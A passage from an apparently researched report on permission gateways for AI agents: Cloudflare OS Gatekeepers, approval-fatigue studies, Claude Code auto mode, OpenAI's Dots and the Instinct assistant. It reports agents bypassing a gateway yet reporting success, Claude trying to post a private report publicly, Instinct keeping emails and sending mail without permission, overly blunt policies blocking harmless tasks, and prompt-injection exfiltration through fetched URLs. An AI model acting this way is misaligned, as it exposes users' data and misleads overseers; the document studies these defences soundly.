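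When an employee wanted to analyse how customers used a feature called journeys, Sierra's engineers built a tool that answers questions about one customer's journey at a time. A separate model first rephrases the question to make sure that it isn't a request for sensitive details, and the agent receives only a summary. A tool that returned every customer's journeys, with labels added by the gateway, would have been easy to write, but Sierra decided not to rely on labels in this case. The design is close to SafeAnswers, though it is harder to limit what a model's summary reveals than what a list of three music genres reveals.

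Sierra made a different compromise for GitHub. GitHub's official MCP server offered hundreds of tools and returned long responses, and agents did better with GitHub's command-line program, which they had learned to use in training. But using that program bypassed the gateway, so Sierra has its internal agent system, Pinecone, create a separate GitHub token that can only read certain repositories. GitHub itself rejects any attempt to delete something with that token, so the restriction doesn't depend on the gateway.

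Thirty-three people at Sierra have also contributed code to the gateway. In July, nearly two-thirds of the changes came from outside the two-engineer team responsible for it, usually because somebody had asked Pinecone to add a tool. Personal data stores never had this many people adding connections. The drawback is that Pinecone, an AI agent, now writes much of the software that restrains AI agents, including 78% of the changes in the ninth week.

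### Cloudflare OS

Cloudflare's employees wanted API keys for company systems so that their AI tools could use those systems. Cloudflare gave all employees a first version of Cloudflare OS in May 2026 and released a rebuilt version as open-source software in August. Jones and Carter write in *Cloudflare OS* that they learned the limits of controlling tools from the first version. The company could tell from an agent's access to an MCP server which tools the agent could call, but not which records it had read. Cloudflare needed to know both once employees began sharing what their agents produced.

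Cloudflare OS runs in a web browser and doesn't replace Windows or Linux. The project's README, quoted in *An agent workspace built on Cloudflare Workers*, justifies the name by comparing how Cloudflare OS manages AI work with how an ordinary operating system manages computing work. Kenton Varda, the lead architect according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare OS*, calls it a remake of Sandstorm. Sandstorm's grains are now called gadgets, and each gadget is a separate copy of an app that holds one document, dashboard or tool. The main difference from Sandstorm is that an agent writes the gadget's code and can change it whenever the user wants something new.

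Varda (2026) gave an example of this in *Gadgets*, a conference talk given before the release. Varda had asked Claude to make a slide deck in an editor that a colleague had built as a gadget. One slide needed a drawing of a cloud, which the editor couldn't produce, so Claude added a field for SVG, a format that describes drawings in code, and wrote the code for the cloud.

SVG files can contain programs, so Claude might have opened a security hole in the editor. Varda answered that security bugs in a gadget don't matter, because the gadget is in a sandbox. Its browser half can't contact other websites or read the user's cookies, and its server half has no network connection. The two halves can reach each other only through the platform.

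The published talk's editors conclude more narrowly that a bug in a gadget needn't give anyone more access than the gadget already had. That is still valuable because, according to InfoQ, Cloudflare's non-technical staff built more than 4,000 tools in 30 days, and no security team could review them all. But a faulty expenses gadget could still add up the receipts wrongly or prepare a payment to the wrong person. The protection also depends on settings. Cloudflare's current software for running such code blocks network access only if a particular option is set to `null`. If a developer leaves the option out, the code gets the same network access as the program that started it.

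Companies are the intended customers, but anyone can run the software on their own computer as a personal cloud, with a language model on the same machine if they want. Varda hopes to run it in a basement for home automation, using connectors for Spotify and the home-control system Home Assistant.

### From request to capability

Suppose a user asks the agent which tasks are still open in a software project.

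1. The user logs in. The agent starts with access to nothing.
2. The agent asks for the project, and the user grants or denies that one resource.
3. If the user agrees, the agent's code receives a capability under a name such as `env.PROJECT`. The code can now call operations on it:

```
const open = await env.PROJECT.listIssues({ state: "open" });
```

4. The call goes to a Gatekeeper, a service gateway written for the particular service. The Gatekeeper checks the policy attached to the capability.
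5. The Gatekeeper adds the credential and sends the request to the service. Neither the agent nor its code ever has the credential.
6. The Gatekeeper removes any fields that the policy hides, records what the agent has read and returns the rest.

If an attacker uses a comment in the project to tell the agent to fetch the company's payroll, the agent has no reference to payroll. It can ask the user for one, but the user would then see a request for payroll during a software task.

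Gatekeepers can divide access more finely than many services do. In Jones and Carter's example, a Gatekeeper for a GitHub account can limit the agent to one repository, let it read the list of issues but not the source code, mask some fields, cap the number of requests and require approval before the agent merges a change. A Gatekeeper for Gmail could in principle let an agent read only the mail from one airline, which no Gmail scope does.

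Because the agent works by writing code, it can also search and filter data without passing all of it to the model. For example, the code could read 500 rows to calculate an average salary and pass only the average to the model. Jones and Carter present this as a way to handle large amounts of data, but it also reduces how much data the model's provider receives.

### Approving a batch of simulated writes

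Cloudflare OS, like agentgate, requires approval for writes but not for reads, though its agent can read only what the user has attached. The two also handle approvals differently. When an agent using agentgate submits a change, the service stays the same until the owner responds. If the agent asks to close 12 duplicate issues and then lists the open issues before the owner responds, the 12 are still on the list.

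Varda explained at the release that a Gatekeeper simulates the outcome of a write so the agent can continue as though the user had approved it. In this example, the Gatekeeper would show the 12 issues as closed, and the agent could write its summary. At the end, the user reviews the closures and anything else in the queue together. Varda hopes this will stop people from turning on automatic approval, which remains available.

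A simulation can only predict what the service itself will do. In the flight example, the agent has to check in, which is a write, and then email the airline's confirmation to a friend. No Gatekeeper can simulate a seat number that the airline hasn't assigned yet, so the user would have to approve the check-in before the agent could prepare the email. Rejecting part of a batch can also cause errors, since the summary is wrong if the user approves 11 of the closures and refuses the other.

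### Alice's salary dashboard

Most service gateways decide whether to allow access when the agent requests data. *Data Read by Agents*, a developer's account of Cloudflare OS based on its source code, gives an example in which deciding then is too early. Alice runs human resources and is allowed to read the payroll database. She has her agent build a dashboard of average salaries and sends the link to Bob, a manager who isn't allowed to read payroll data. Every check on Alice's request was correct, but the dashboard Bob is about to open contains payroll data.

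Cloudflare OS deals with this by keeping a list of every source that a workspace has read. A workspace holds the conversation with the agent, its files and the gadgets it has made. Whenever a Gatekeeper reads something, it reports the source and the permission required to a central component, which stores them. When Bob clicks the link, the system goes through the list and checks each source again with Bob's credentials. He gets in only if he could have read all of them himself:

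```
sources the workspace has read   O      = {payroll, staff directory}
sources Bob may read             R(Bob) = {staff directory, team calendar}

Bob may open the workspace only if O ⊆ R(Bob)

payroll is in O but not in R(Bob), so the system refuses.
```

The order of events doesn't matter. If Alice and Bob already share a workspace that has used only the staff directory, and Alice asks the agent to add salaries, the system blocks the agent from reading them, because that would put data in the workspace that Bob isn't allowed to see. Alice can do the salary analysis in a separate workspace.

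For the most sensitive sources, a Gatekeeper can mark the data as readable only by the owner. Once an agent has read such data, the workspace can no longer add collaborators or fetch pages from the public web.

This is a coarse form of information flow control. It combines sources by the same rule as FIDES, but FIDES and GAAP label individual values, while Cloudflare OS keeps one list for the entire workspace. Cloudflare OS therefore doesn't have to work out which chart contains salary data, and an agent can't disguise the data by rewording it. But if Alice's agent consulted payroll once and then produced a lunch menu in the same workspace, Bob couldn't open the menu.

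Alice can also share a blueprint, which contains a gadget's code without its data, conversation history or credentials. Bob could then start his own copy of the dashboard and connect it to whatever he has permission to read. *Data Read by Agents* reports that a blueprint is the only way to share when a service is connected through an ordinary MCP server, because Cloudflare OS doesn't let people share a connection that contains a credential.

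### Whether secrets can leave without approval

Varda made a stronger claim than Jones and Carter, saying at the release that an agent has practically no way to leak a secret it has read unless the user approves a later write. Varda's reasoning was that the sandbox has no network connection, so everything has to go through a Gatekeeper, and Gatekeepers hold writes until the user approves them.

*Data Read by Agents* found that this wasn't true of every route in the August code. The list of sources governs who can open and share a workspace. Fetching web pages, calling the language model and publishing blueprints each have separate controls, and no single check covers all outgoing data.

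Web fetches matter most for an attack. Fetching a page looks like a read, but the address can contain stolen data, which is how ShadowLeak worked. Cloudflare OS blocks this route for sources marked as owner-only. For other private data, the protection depends on how the web-fetching tool handles addresses. The source-code reading means that Varda's statement fits the design better than the software at release, though the reading doesn't include a working attack and a separate control may still be effective. Jones and Carter say that reading sensitive data can stop an agent from making outbound requests, and Varda described the tracking as unfinished. Cloudflare may have closed the gap since.

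Everything the agent shows the language model goes to the company that runs the model, without the permission that GAAP would require. Calls that pass through AI Gateway also go through Cloudflare. The calls to the model are a leak only if the user distrusts the company that runs it. Varda acknowledges that the design assumes a trustworthy provider and suggests a local model for anyone who disagrees.

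Blueprints should contain no data, but an agent might write something confidential into the code, such as a list of client names in a menu. Varda conceded this and said that Cloudflare could restrict blueprints from workspaces that have read secrets, though this might annoy people more than help them.

These gaps matter more to a person at home than to a company. *Data Read by Agents* advises developers that someone who works alone on a local machine doesn't need a list of sources, while someone whose agent can also reach the public web should concentrate on what the agent sends out. The check on Bob, the most complete part of the system, is therefore the part that helps a home user least. Home users rely most on the outbound controls, which are the least unified.

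### Faulty Gatekeepers and blunt policies

The check on Bob works only if every Gatekeeper reports every read, which the central component can't enforce. According to *Data Read by Agents*, a Gatekeeper could miss records when results span several pages, when the data comes from a cache or when one session starts another.

The reports also have to be specific about what the agent read. Suppose a payroll system lets all employees see their own payslips. If the Gatekeeper records only that Alice's agent read "payroll", and Bob has some access to payroll, the check could let him see everyone's salary. InfoQ similarly qualified Varda's claim that a gadget can't leak itself to an attacker, noting that a company could configure a Gatekeeper to grant too much access.

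Sandstorm had too few apps, and Varda expects AI to prevent that this time by generating both the apps and the Gatekeepers. Cloudflare has already built many Gatekeepers with AI and is working on a system that would produce one from a service's documentation. By October, Cloudflare had announced ready-made connections to services including Asana, Box, GitHub and Notion.

A bug in an AI-written Gatekeeper is much riskier than one in an AI-written gadget. Users can tolerate bugs in gadgets because the sandbox and the Gatekeepers contain them. A Gatekeeper holds the credential, enforces the policy and keeps the record, and nothing comparable contains it. The argument for letting an AI write gadgets without a security review therefore doesn't extend to Gatekeepers.

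A Gatekeeper that works correctly can still block harmless tasks. It can mark a read as so sensitive that the agent may not write anywhere else afterwards. Varda says this is how Cloudflare could connect the system to its own customer and revenue data, but also calls the current policies blunt and perhaps too restrictive. For example, an agent that has looked up a customer's address couldn't then book a courier to it. Strict rules also stopped many harmless tasks in Costa and colleagues' tests. Jones and Carter publish no figures for Cloudflare OS on completed tasks or attacks.

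### The sandbox under the gadgets

Sandstorm ran each document in its own container, a sealed-off part of a Linux system. Varda now says this never worked well, because a document could take seconds to open and use hundreds of megabytes of memory. Cloudflare OS uses isolates, which come from the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. An isolate keeps a program from reading memory outside its own area, even when many programs run in the same process. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, this lets one machine hold many thousands of programs.

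Isolates start quickly because they share so much, but that sharing also means a bug in the engine could let one program reach another's data. Cloudflare adds further defences to its hosted service. It moves some programs into their own processes, and it freezes the clock while code runs because some attacks infer secrets from tiny differences in timing.

People who host Cloudflare OS themselves don't get those defences automatically. The isolates run on an open-source program, workerd, whose documentation warns that it is not a hardened sandbox on its own. The documentation advises running workerd inside something stronger, such as a virtual machine, if the code might be malicious. Home users should follow this advice, because code that an agent wrote after reading a stranger's email could well be malicious.

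Hosting with a large company also has risks. In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that researchers at the security company Accomplish had found a flaw in Cloudflare Containers, another of its services for running code. When a customer deleted a container, the service returned its disk space to a shared pool without wiping it. SC Media's *Cloudflare Containers vulnerability allowed data leakage* explains that another customer could write a little data to an unused block and then read the whole block, recovering up to 60 kilobytes of the data previously stored there, including parts of databases. Cloudflare fixed the flaw and found no evidence that criminals had used it.

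The flaw affected the service that some customers use to run agents' code, but it didn't affect gadgets, because they don't run in containers. Jones and Carter say, though, that Cloudflare is adding containers to Cloudflare OS for software development.

### One gateway for every account

A gateway makes an agent's access easier to manage by routing it through one place, where the owner can see what the agent has done and cut it off. But an attacker who takes over the gateway can reach every account connected to it, and the logs may show which ones are worth opening first. If the gateway fails, everything that depends on it also stops working.

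The concentration grows if many customers use the same provider. In October, Cloudflare (2026) opened a waiting list for a version of Cloudflare OS that it will run for companies. Cloudflare can probably secure the system better than most companies would secure their own copy, and almost certainly better than a home user with a forgotten server would. But a flaw in the managed version could expose many companies at once.

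Designers can limit the damage by dividing the gateway. Cloudflare OS has a separate Gatekeeper for each service, so a fault in the one for GitHub needn't expose the credential for Notion. Narrow credentials also help. If somebody steals the GitHub token that Pinecone gives to Sierra's agents, the thief can read certain repositories but can't change anything. Gmail's scopes don't allow such a narrow token, so a thief who breaks into a gateway for Gmail can read all of the owner's mail, including any the agent wasn't allowed to see.

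## How people grant, refuse and withdraw access (2025–2026)

GAAP, agentgate and Cloudflare OS all pause at some point for a person to approve or refuse a request. Their designers know much less about that person than about the software. Users refuse some requests, approve others without reading them, and sometimes want the data back afterwards.

### What people say they would share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant using vignettes (short invented scenarios). For example, a user might want last year's tax filing details, and a tax tool might request the user's Social Security number. Participants could tell the assistant to always share the item, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it.

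Each person answered 20 of these questions, plus five about which tools and data a task needs. Five of the 20 included requests for data the task didn't need, and participants were warned to watch for this.

| Area | Always share | Never share | Participants who allowed everything or refused everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | About 85% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 49–56% |
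| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | About 85% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 32–44% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 32–44% |
| Work | 30.8% | 8.6% | 49–56% |
| Social life | 30.4% | 8.1% | 49–56% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 32–44% |

Choices also varied a lot within an area. In travel, participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of calendar requests but only 17.8% of requests to a cloud drive, because the drive held passport scans and visas. They withheld passport information 54.0% of the time even though the task required it, so an assistant checking them in for a flight would often have been unable to finish.

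Participants under 25 chose "always share" 35.0% of the time, compared with 25.5% for those over 55. People who knew AI tools well also shared more. Those who had named travel as a privacy worry chose "always share" much less often for travel (20.3%), but those worried about finance answered almost exactly like everyone else.

By the researchers' standard, nobody got every decision right, and only 18.7% of participants got at least nine in ten right. The standard counts withholding necessary data as a mistake, which is harsh on someone who would rather type in a passport number than let an assistant fetch it. Sharing unnecessary data is harder to defend, and only 3.0% of participants never did it. Wu and colleagues also compared people's permissions with their own judgement of what each task required:

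| The data was | The participant thought it was | How often they shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Necessary | 89% |
| Necessary | Unnecessary | 67% |
| Unnecessary | Necessary | 78% |
| Unnecessary | Unnecessary | 38% |

The researchers interpret the 78% as a sign that people believe an agent even when it is wrong. But these participants had judged the data necessary, so they may have misunderstood the task. The 38% is more troubling, because in those cases people recognised that the task didn't need the data and shared it anyway.

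Mistakes by the assistant made some people more careful. The share of participants who chose "never share" at least once was 68% when requests contained only necessary data and 79% when they also contained unnecessary data. The share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 83% to 74%, though part of that drop may only reflect that fewer questions included unnecessary data.

### Predicting the next answer

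Wu and colleagues then tested whether software could learn these preferences and answer for the user. Their predictor gives a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a description of the person and their earlier decisions. It adds suggestions from collaborative filtering, which looks at what participants with similar answers chose.

| Information or rule used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No earlier decisions by this person | 66.9% |
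| Decisions on one to four earlier requests | 77.7% |
| Decisions on all earlier requests (4 to 16) | 85.1% |
| All earlier requests, answering only when confident | 94.4%, on 25.9% of decisions |

People allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data, so a rule that always allowed sharing would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any history, the predictor was slightly less accurate than that rule but much safer, because it wrongly allowed 30.6% of the requests people had refused, while the rule would have allowed all of them. With full history, the predictor wrongly allowed 15.2% of those requests.

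The predictor still overrides about one refusal in seven. Restricting it to confident answers reduces errors but leaves the user to answer almost three-quarters of the requests. Accuracy fell to 59.1% for payment details, mostly because the predictor refused requests that people would have allowed, and to 49.0% for one participant who shared freely in some areas and rarely in others.

The test was also easier than real use because Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers, about 45% of the total. In the rest, people wanted the assistant to check with them next time, probably because the right choice depended on the circumstances. A predictor that learns from people's choices will also learn their habit of sharing too much.

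Hypothetical choices can show which data people consider sensitive and whether their preferences are consistent enough to learn, but not what the same people would do with their own passport number when they have a flight to catch. They might be more careful with real data, or less careful in a hurry. The study also opened with questions about privacy, which tend to make people more cautious. And 20 questions in an 18-minute study can't reproduce the effect of months of prompts.

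### What developers approve

Anthropic has measured that effect in Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how people handle unsafe commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

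Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A busy GAAP user, facing about 30 questions a day, would reach 50 on the second day, although prompts spread over two days may be less tiring than the same number in one sitting.

Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). Human testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

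The testers had less reason to care than developers working on their own code, so the 13.6% figure may understate how well people do when they have something to lose. Low motivation doesn't easily explain, however, why their performance got worse within a session. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and wants agents to run longer without interruption. The comparison omits how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, and a classifier that blocks too much would score well on a test made up of dangerous commands.

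Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

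On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, not just the coding tool. The published figures cover only coding, and they apply unevenly to personal data. Any competent programmer can see that deleting a production database is dangerous, but whether Anna may have Maria's passport number depends on what Maria wants, which a classifier can only guess. However, Maria would understand a question about Anna much more easily than many developers understand a long shell command.

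One of Anthropic's examples resembles a leak of personal data. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. A classifier can catch this kind of leak without knowing much about the user's preferences, because hardly anyone wants a private document on a public website.

### Four ways to handle a request

| Method | Example | Typical error |
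|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Claude Code's earlier default | The user approves out of habit |
| Remember the answer | "Always allow" in ChatGPT | An old answer covers a new purpose |
| Ask about a batch | Simulated changes in Cloudflare OS | A bad item gets through among good ones |
| Let a model decide | Claude's auto mode | The model is wrong and the user never sees it |

People who tire of prompts often give much broader permission than they need to. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any command that started Python, and a Python program can do nearly anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval turned off altogether. Prompting too often can therefore result in less oversight than prompting rarely.

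People may pay more attention when they review several actions together. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections were probably about the quality of the plan rather than its safety, but they show that people read some of what they are asked to approve. Reviewing a plan is less useful for controlling disclosure, because the agent usually presents it before reading the data. For example, a user might approve "Email the confirmation to Anna" without knowing that the confirmation contains a passport number.

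ChatGPT combines several of these methods. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the choices a user may see when the assistant wants to act in a connected app. The user can refuse, allow the action once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account. For some personal accounts, the user can also allow all supported actions from then on. Allowing only low-risk actions in future is a sensible compromise if OpenAI's idea of low risk matches the user's. The two could differ over a short email, which is routine for most people but not when it goes to an estranged relative.

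Anthropic's figures support letting software decide routine cases and asking the user only in the few where nobody else knows the answer. The user then needs a record of what the software allowed in order to find its mistakes.

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026. Each dot is an agent with its own computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud. It keeps working between conversations and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just launched Dots* describes an early tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it.

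To notice such things, a dot looks through connected apps without a specific request. During this background research, it can read but can't send messages, change anything or control the browser. This limits what a planted email can make the dot do at that moment, but the dot can still read the email, and no request from the user explains why it is doing so.

For other work, the user can set which actions the dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. A separate automatic review checks actions that could affect accounts or share information. OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money, and designed the dot to ask before making a payment or booking, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which cites OpenAI's help pages.

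Since 2 December, a dot has also been able to sign in to some websites with saved passwords. With the password manager 1Password, the user checks the site's address and approves the login, and the model never receives the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires. One approval for an airline's website could cover several visits, including some for purposes the user hadn't thought of when approving the login.

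Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends instructions such as drafting emails without sending them and never treating a budget as permission to spend. It also cautions that telling a dot to respect privacy isn't the same as restricting its access. An instruction can be lost, as happened when OpenClaw was emptying an inbox.

Users have less control over what a dot learns than over what it does. Dots share memories with ChatGPT, and users can't currently view, change or delete a dot's individual memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing, but the dot keeps what it already has. On personal plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting determines whether OpenAI may train on a dot's actions and data from connected apps, and users can turn it off. OpenAI excludes some connected sources from training and doesn't train on business customers' data by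 default. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* says that information from Gmail, Calendar and Drive may help personalise ChatGPT if memory is on.

Meta's Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to a Sensor Tower estimate quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. Muse leaves more of the decision about when to interrupt the user to another model, Sentinel, an agent that guards its internet connection and requests permission only when it determines that this is necessary. The quality of a user's consent therefore depends partly on which permission requests Sentinel doesn't make.

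### Instinct and the emails it kept

The clearest public dispute about withdrawing access concerns Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology. It connects to a user's email, messages, calendar and devices, and takes requests by text message. In August 2026, during private testing, some testers praised it highly and others complained about how it handled their data.

Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her email and found it was still summarising her inbox, according to Captain Compliance. The agent said it had kept message contents to search later, The Geek's *Персональный ИИ-агент Instinct вызвал вопросы к приватности пользователей* reports. Peter Yang, a product designer, reported that Instinct would not delete his Gmail records when he asked. Another tester said Instinct had sent an email without permission. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* adds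 that testers thought attackers could easily trick the agent, and that the terms of service gave the company a broad, perpetual licence to train models on users' material.

OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, describes the first complaint differently. It says Instinct continued to access inboxes after users revoked its permission, which would mean that revocation had failed. The agent's own explanation suggests instead that it was using stored copies. Neither the AI-generated summary nor the agent's account of its own workings is strong evidence. An email that arrives after a user disconnects the account could help distinguish the two explanations. If it appears in Instinct's summary, Instinct still has access.

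The Geek reported that the developers had not commented publicly. Yang said the team later added a setting for deleting data from outside services, so they responded to at least one of the complaints.

Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, treats revoking access and deleting data as separate steps. Users can revoke access to their Google account in the settings or by telling the agent. They can also request deletion of the Google data Instinct has collected, or delete their Instinct account, which also removes that data.

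The policy allows Instinct to train models on what users share unless they opt out. Opting out applies only from then on, and Instinct may keep using models it has already trained. It may still train on material flagged for a safety review. Data received directly from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive, is exempt from training. But the exemption does not seem to cover a copy of an email that reaches Instinct another way, such as when the user forwards it by text message or has it open while Instinct records the screen.

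| | ChatGPT Dots | Instinct |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Connected apps, websites, shared ChatGPT memories | Connected accounts, messages and documents; voice and location if enabled |
| Training on a personal user's data | Depends on a setting; some sources excluded | Yes, unless the user opts out; data directly from Google Workspace excluded |
| What disconnecting does | Stops new access through that connection | Stops new access |
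| How to remove what it kept | No way to delete a single dot memory | Deletion request, a setting for outside data, or deleting the account |

### Why revoking a token recalls nothing

When the user revokes an access token, the mail service refuses the assistant's next request. But the service has no control over emails it has already sent to the assistant, because those are now on another company's computers.

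Suppose Maria connects an assistant to her Gmail account on Monday. It reads 2,000 emails, builds a search index from them and saves a note about her hospital appointment in May. If she revokes its access on Wednesday, Gmail would reject any later attempt to read new mail, but the assistant could still use the index or the note to answer a question about her appointment. To Maria, it would look as if the assistant still had access to her mailbox.

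| Where the data is now | What removes it |
|---|---|
| The assistant's stored copies and search index | The company deletes them |
| The assistant's memory | The user or company deletes the memory, if the product allows it |
| Records at the company running the model | That company deletes them, or their retention period ends |
| A model trained on the data | Usually only retraining or withdrawing the model |
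| Someone the assistant emailed | The recipient deletes the email |

A company could honestly delete every email it copied but overlook the notes derived from them, such as the sentence about the hospital, because it stores memories in a different system. Labels like those GAAP and FIDES use could help if the company kept them on stored memories and deleted everything labeled "Maria's Gmail". This would also delete some harmless notes.

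Website logins are another kind of access that users may need to withdraw. After a dot logs in to an airline's site, a cookie in the dot's browser keeps it signed in. Disconnecting 1Password stops the dot from using that vault for new logins but presumably leaves the existing session open. To sign the dot out, the user has to clear the site's cookies in the dot's browser settings.

A user can therefore limit the problem most effectively before connecting anything, by granting access to less data or choosing an assistant that keeps less.

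### Who pays when an agent overspends

Douglas J. Wood, a media and technology lawyer, told CBS News that cardholders bear the loss if an agent with access to their payment card buys the wrong thing. He reasons that giving an agent a card number makes it an authorised user, so the card issuer will argue that the owner authorised the purchase, and federal protection against loss won't apply.

In the US, Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic payments, including debit card purchases and bank transfers. Its official commentary makes consumers liable when they let someone use a card and that person exceeds the permission. Consumers remain liable until they tell the bank that the permission has ended. The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker, so a bank would still have to argue that the rule covers software.

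Credit cards come under a different law, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Under that law, a purchase isn't unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Wood's view is plausible under either law when an agent misunderstands its owner. It is less certain when an attacker takes control of the agent through prompt injection, because the owner gave the attacker no authority.

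With OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, a dot needs the user's approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, for each purchase. That should prevent many mistakes, but it would probably make it harder to dispute a purchase the user approved without reading. A dot can also pay with cards saved on shops' websites. Those purchases require approval too, but they don't go through the wallet.

### Why people accept the trade

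Chris Franco, the entrepreneur whose agents look for forgotten subscriptions, thinks he had little privacy left to give up. He told CBS News that people have given personal data to advertising platforms for 20 years and got only better-targeted advertisements in return, while an agent saves him hours of work. He knows it can read about sensitive family matters in his inbox, but he thinks the benefits outweigh the risk. He gives it strict instructions and monitors it.

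His comparison works better for confidentiality than for integrity. An advertising platform can learn a lot about Franco, but it can't cancel his insurance or email his clients. Some of the family matters in his inbox also concern other people, who didn't agree to the trade and don't benefit from it.

Others would allow only some tasks. Lynette Owens, a consumer education expert, is happy to have an agent compare prices but wouldn't give it a credit card. Matt Fredrikson, who founded Gray Swan, allows his own agents considerable autonomy and monitors them with tools his company makes. For people without such tools, he suggests asking the agent to explain in plain language how it completed a task. This can reveal an honest misunderstanding. But the agents that bypassed Sierra's gateway reported success, so a log the agent can't edit is better evidence.

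Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, worries about whose interests a shopping agent serves. She told CBS News that Walmart's agent, Sparky, raised the average value of customers' baskets by almost 40% compared with ordinary browsing. Some of that difference may be because people planning a large purchase are more likely to use the agent. But Walmart profits when customers spend more, and a prompt to approve each purchase wouldn't reveal that a cheaper product was missing from the choices.

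Fredrikson and Sandra Matz, a psychologist at Columbia Business School, both compare an agent to a human assistant. Fredrikson notes that people trust a human assistant because they chose that person and have built a relationship. Matz wouldn't trust an agent with anything she wouldn't entrust to another person, and she sees one reason to trust the agent less. A human assistant tempted to reveal a secret may feel guilty, and she doesn't expect an agent to have that restraint.
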